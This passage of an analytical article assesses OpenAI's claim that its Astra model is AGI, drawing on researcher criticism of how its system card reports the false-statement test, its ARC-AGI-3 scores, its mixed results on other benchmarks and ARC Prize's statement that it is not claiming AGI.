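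Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers whom Forlini quotes, complained that Astra's system card gives hardly any detail about the test of false statements, not even the number of questions. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is large or just noise. Vincent Sunn Chen of the company Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, because model versions and settings often shift in the last days before a launch. He proposed that companies state what they changed whenever they revise a published score.

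### Which parts of the AGI claim hold

Astra's abilities in mathematics, hacking and unfamiliar games are real. Its improvement over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 holds under equal conditions, and ARC Prize again described a "step-function change". The change looks less abrupt when compared with other companies' models, since Opus 5 had already scored 30.2% with the standard scaffold. OpenAI says that it did not design its scaffold for the test, but that statement covers only the software and leaves open whether Astra was trained on similar games.

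Generality matters most for AGI, and the outside evidence for it is mixed. TNW reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its index of general ability, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra's hallucination rate on the firm's test of factual knowledge was 51%, down from Sol's 92%. But it did worse than Sol on a test of economically valuable tasks and on several others, including one of reasoning over long documents. A model could be AGI without leading every test, but these uneven results don't show that Astra matches people across most kinds of work.

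ARC Prize, whose test produced OpenAI's most striking number, wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said before the launch that a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and most real work has neither. The scores support the claim, on ARC Prize's definition, only for games of this kind. The most relevant evidence under OpenAI's definition would be how often Astra completes ordinary paid work without help, compared with the people who do that work now.
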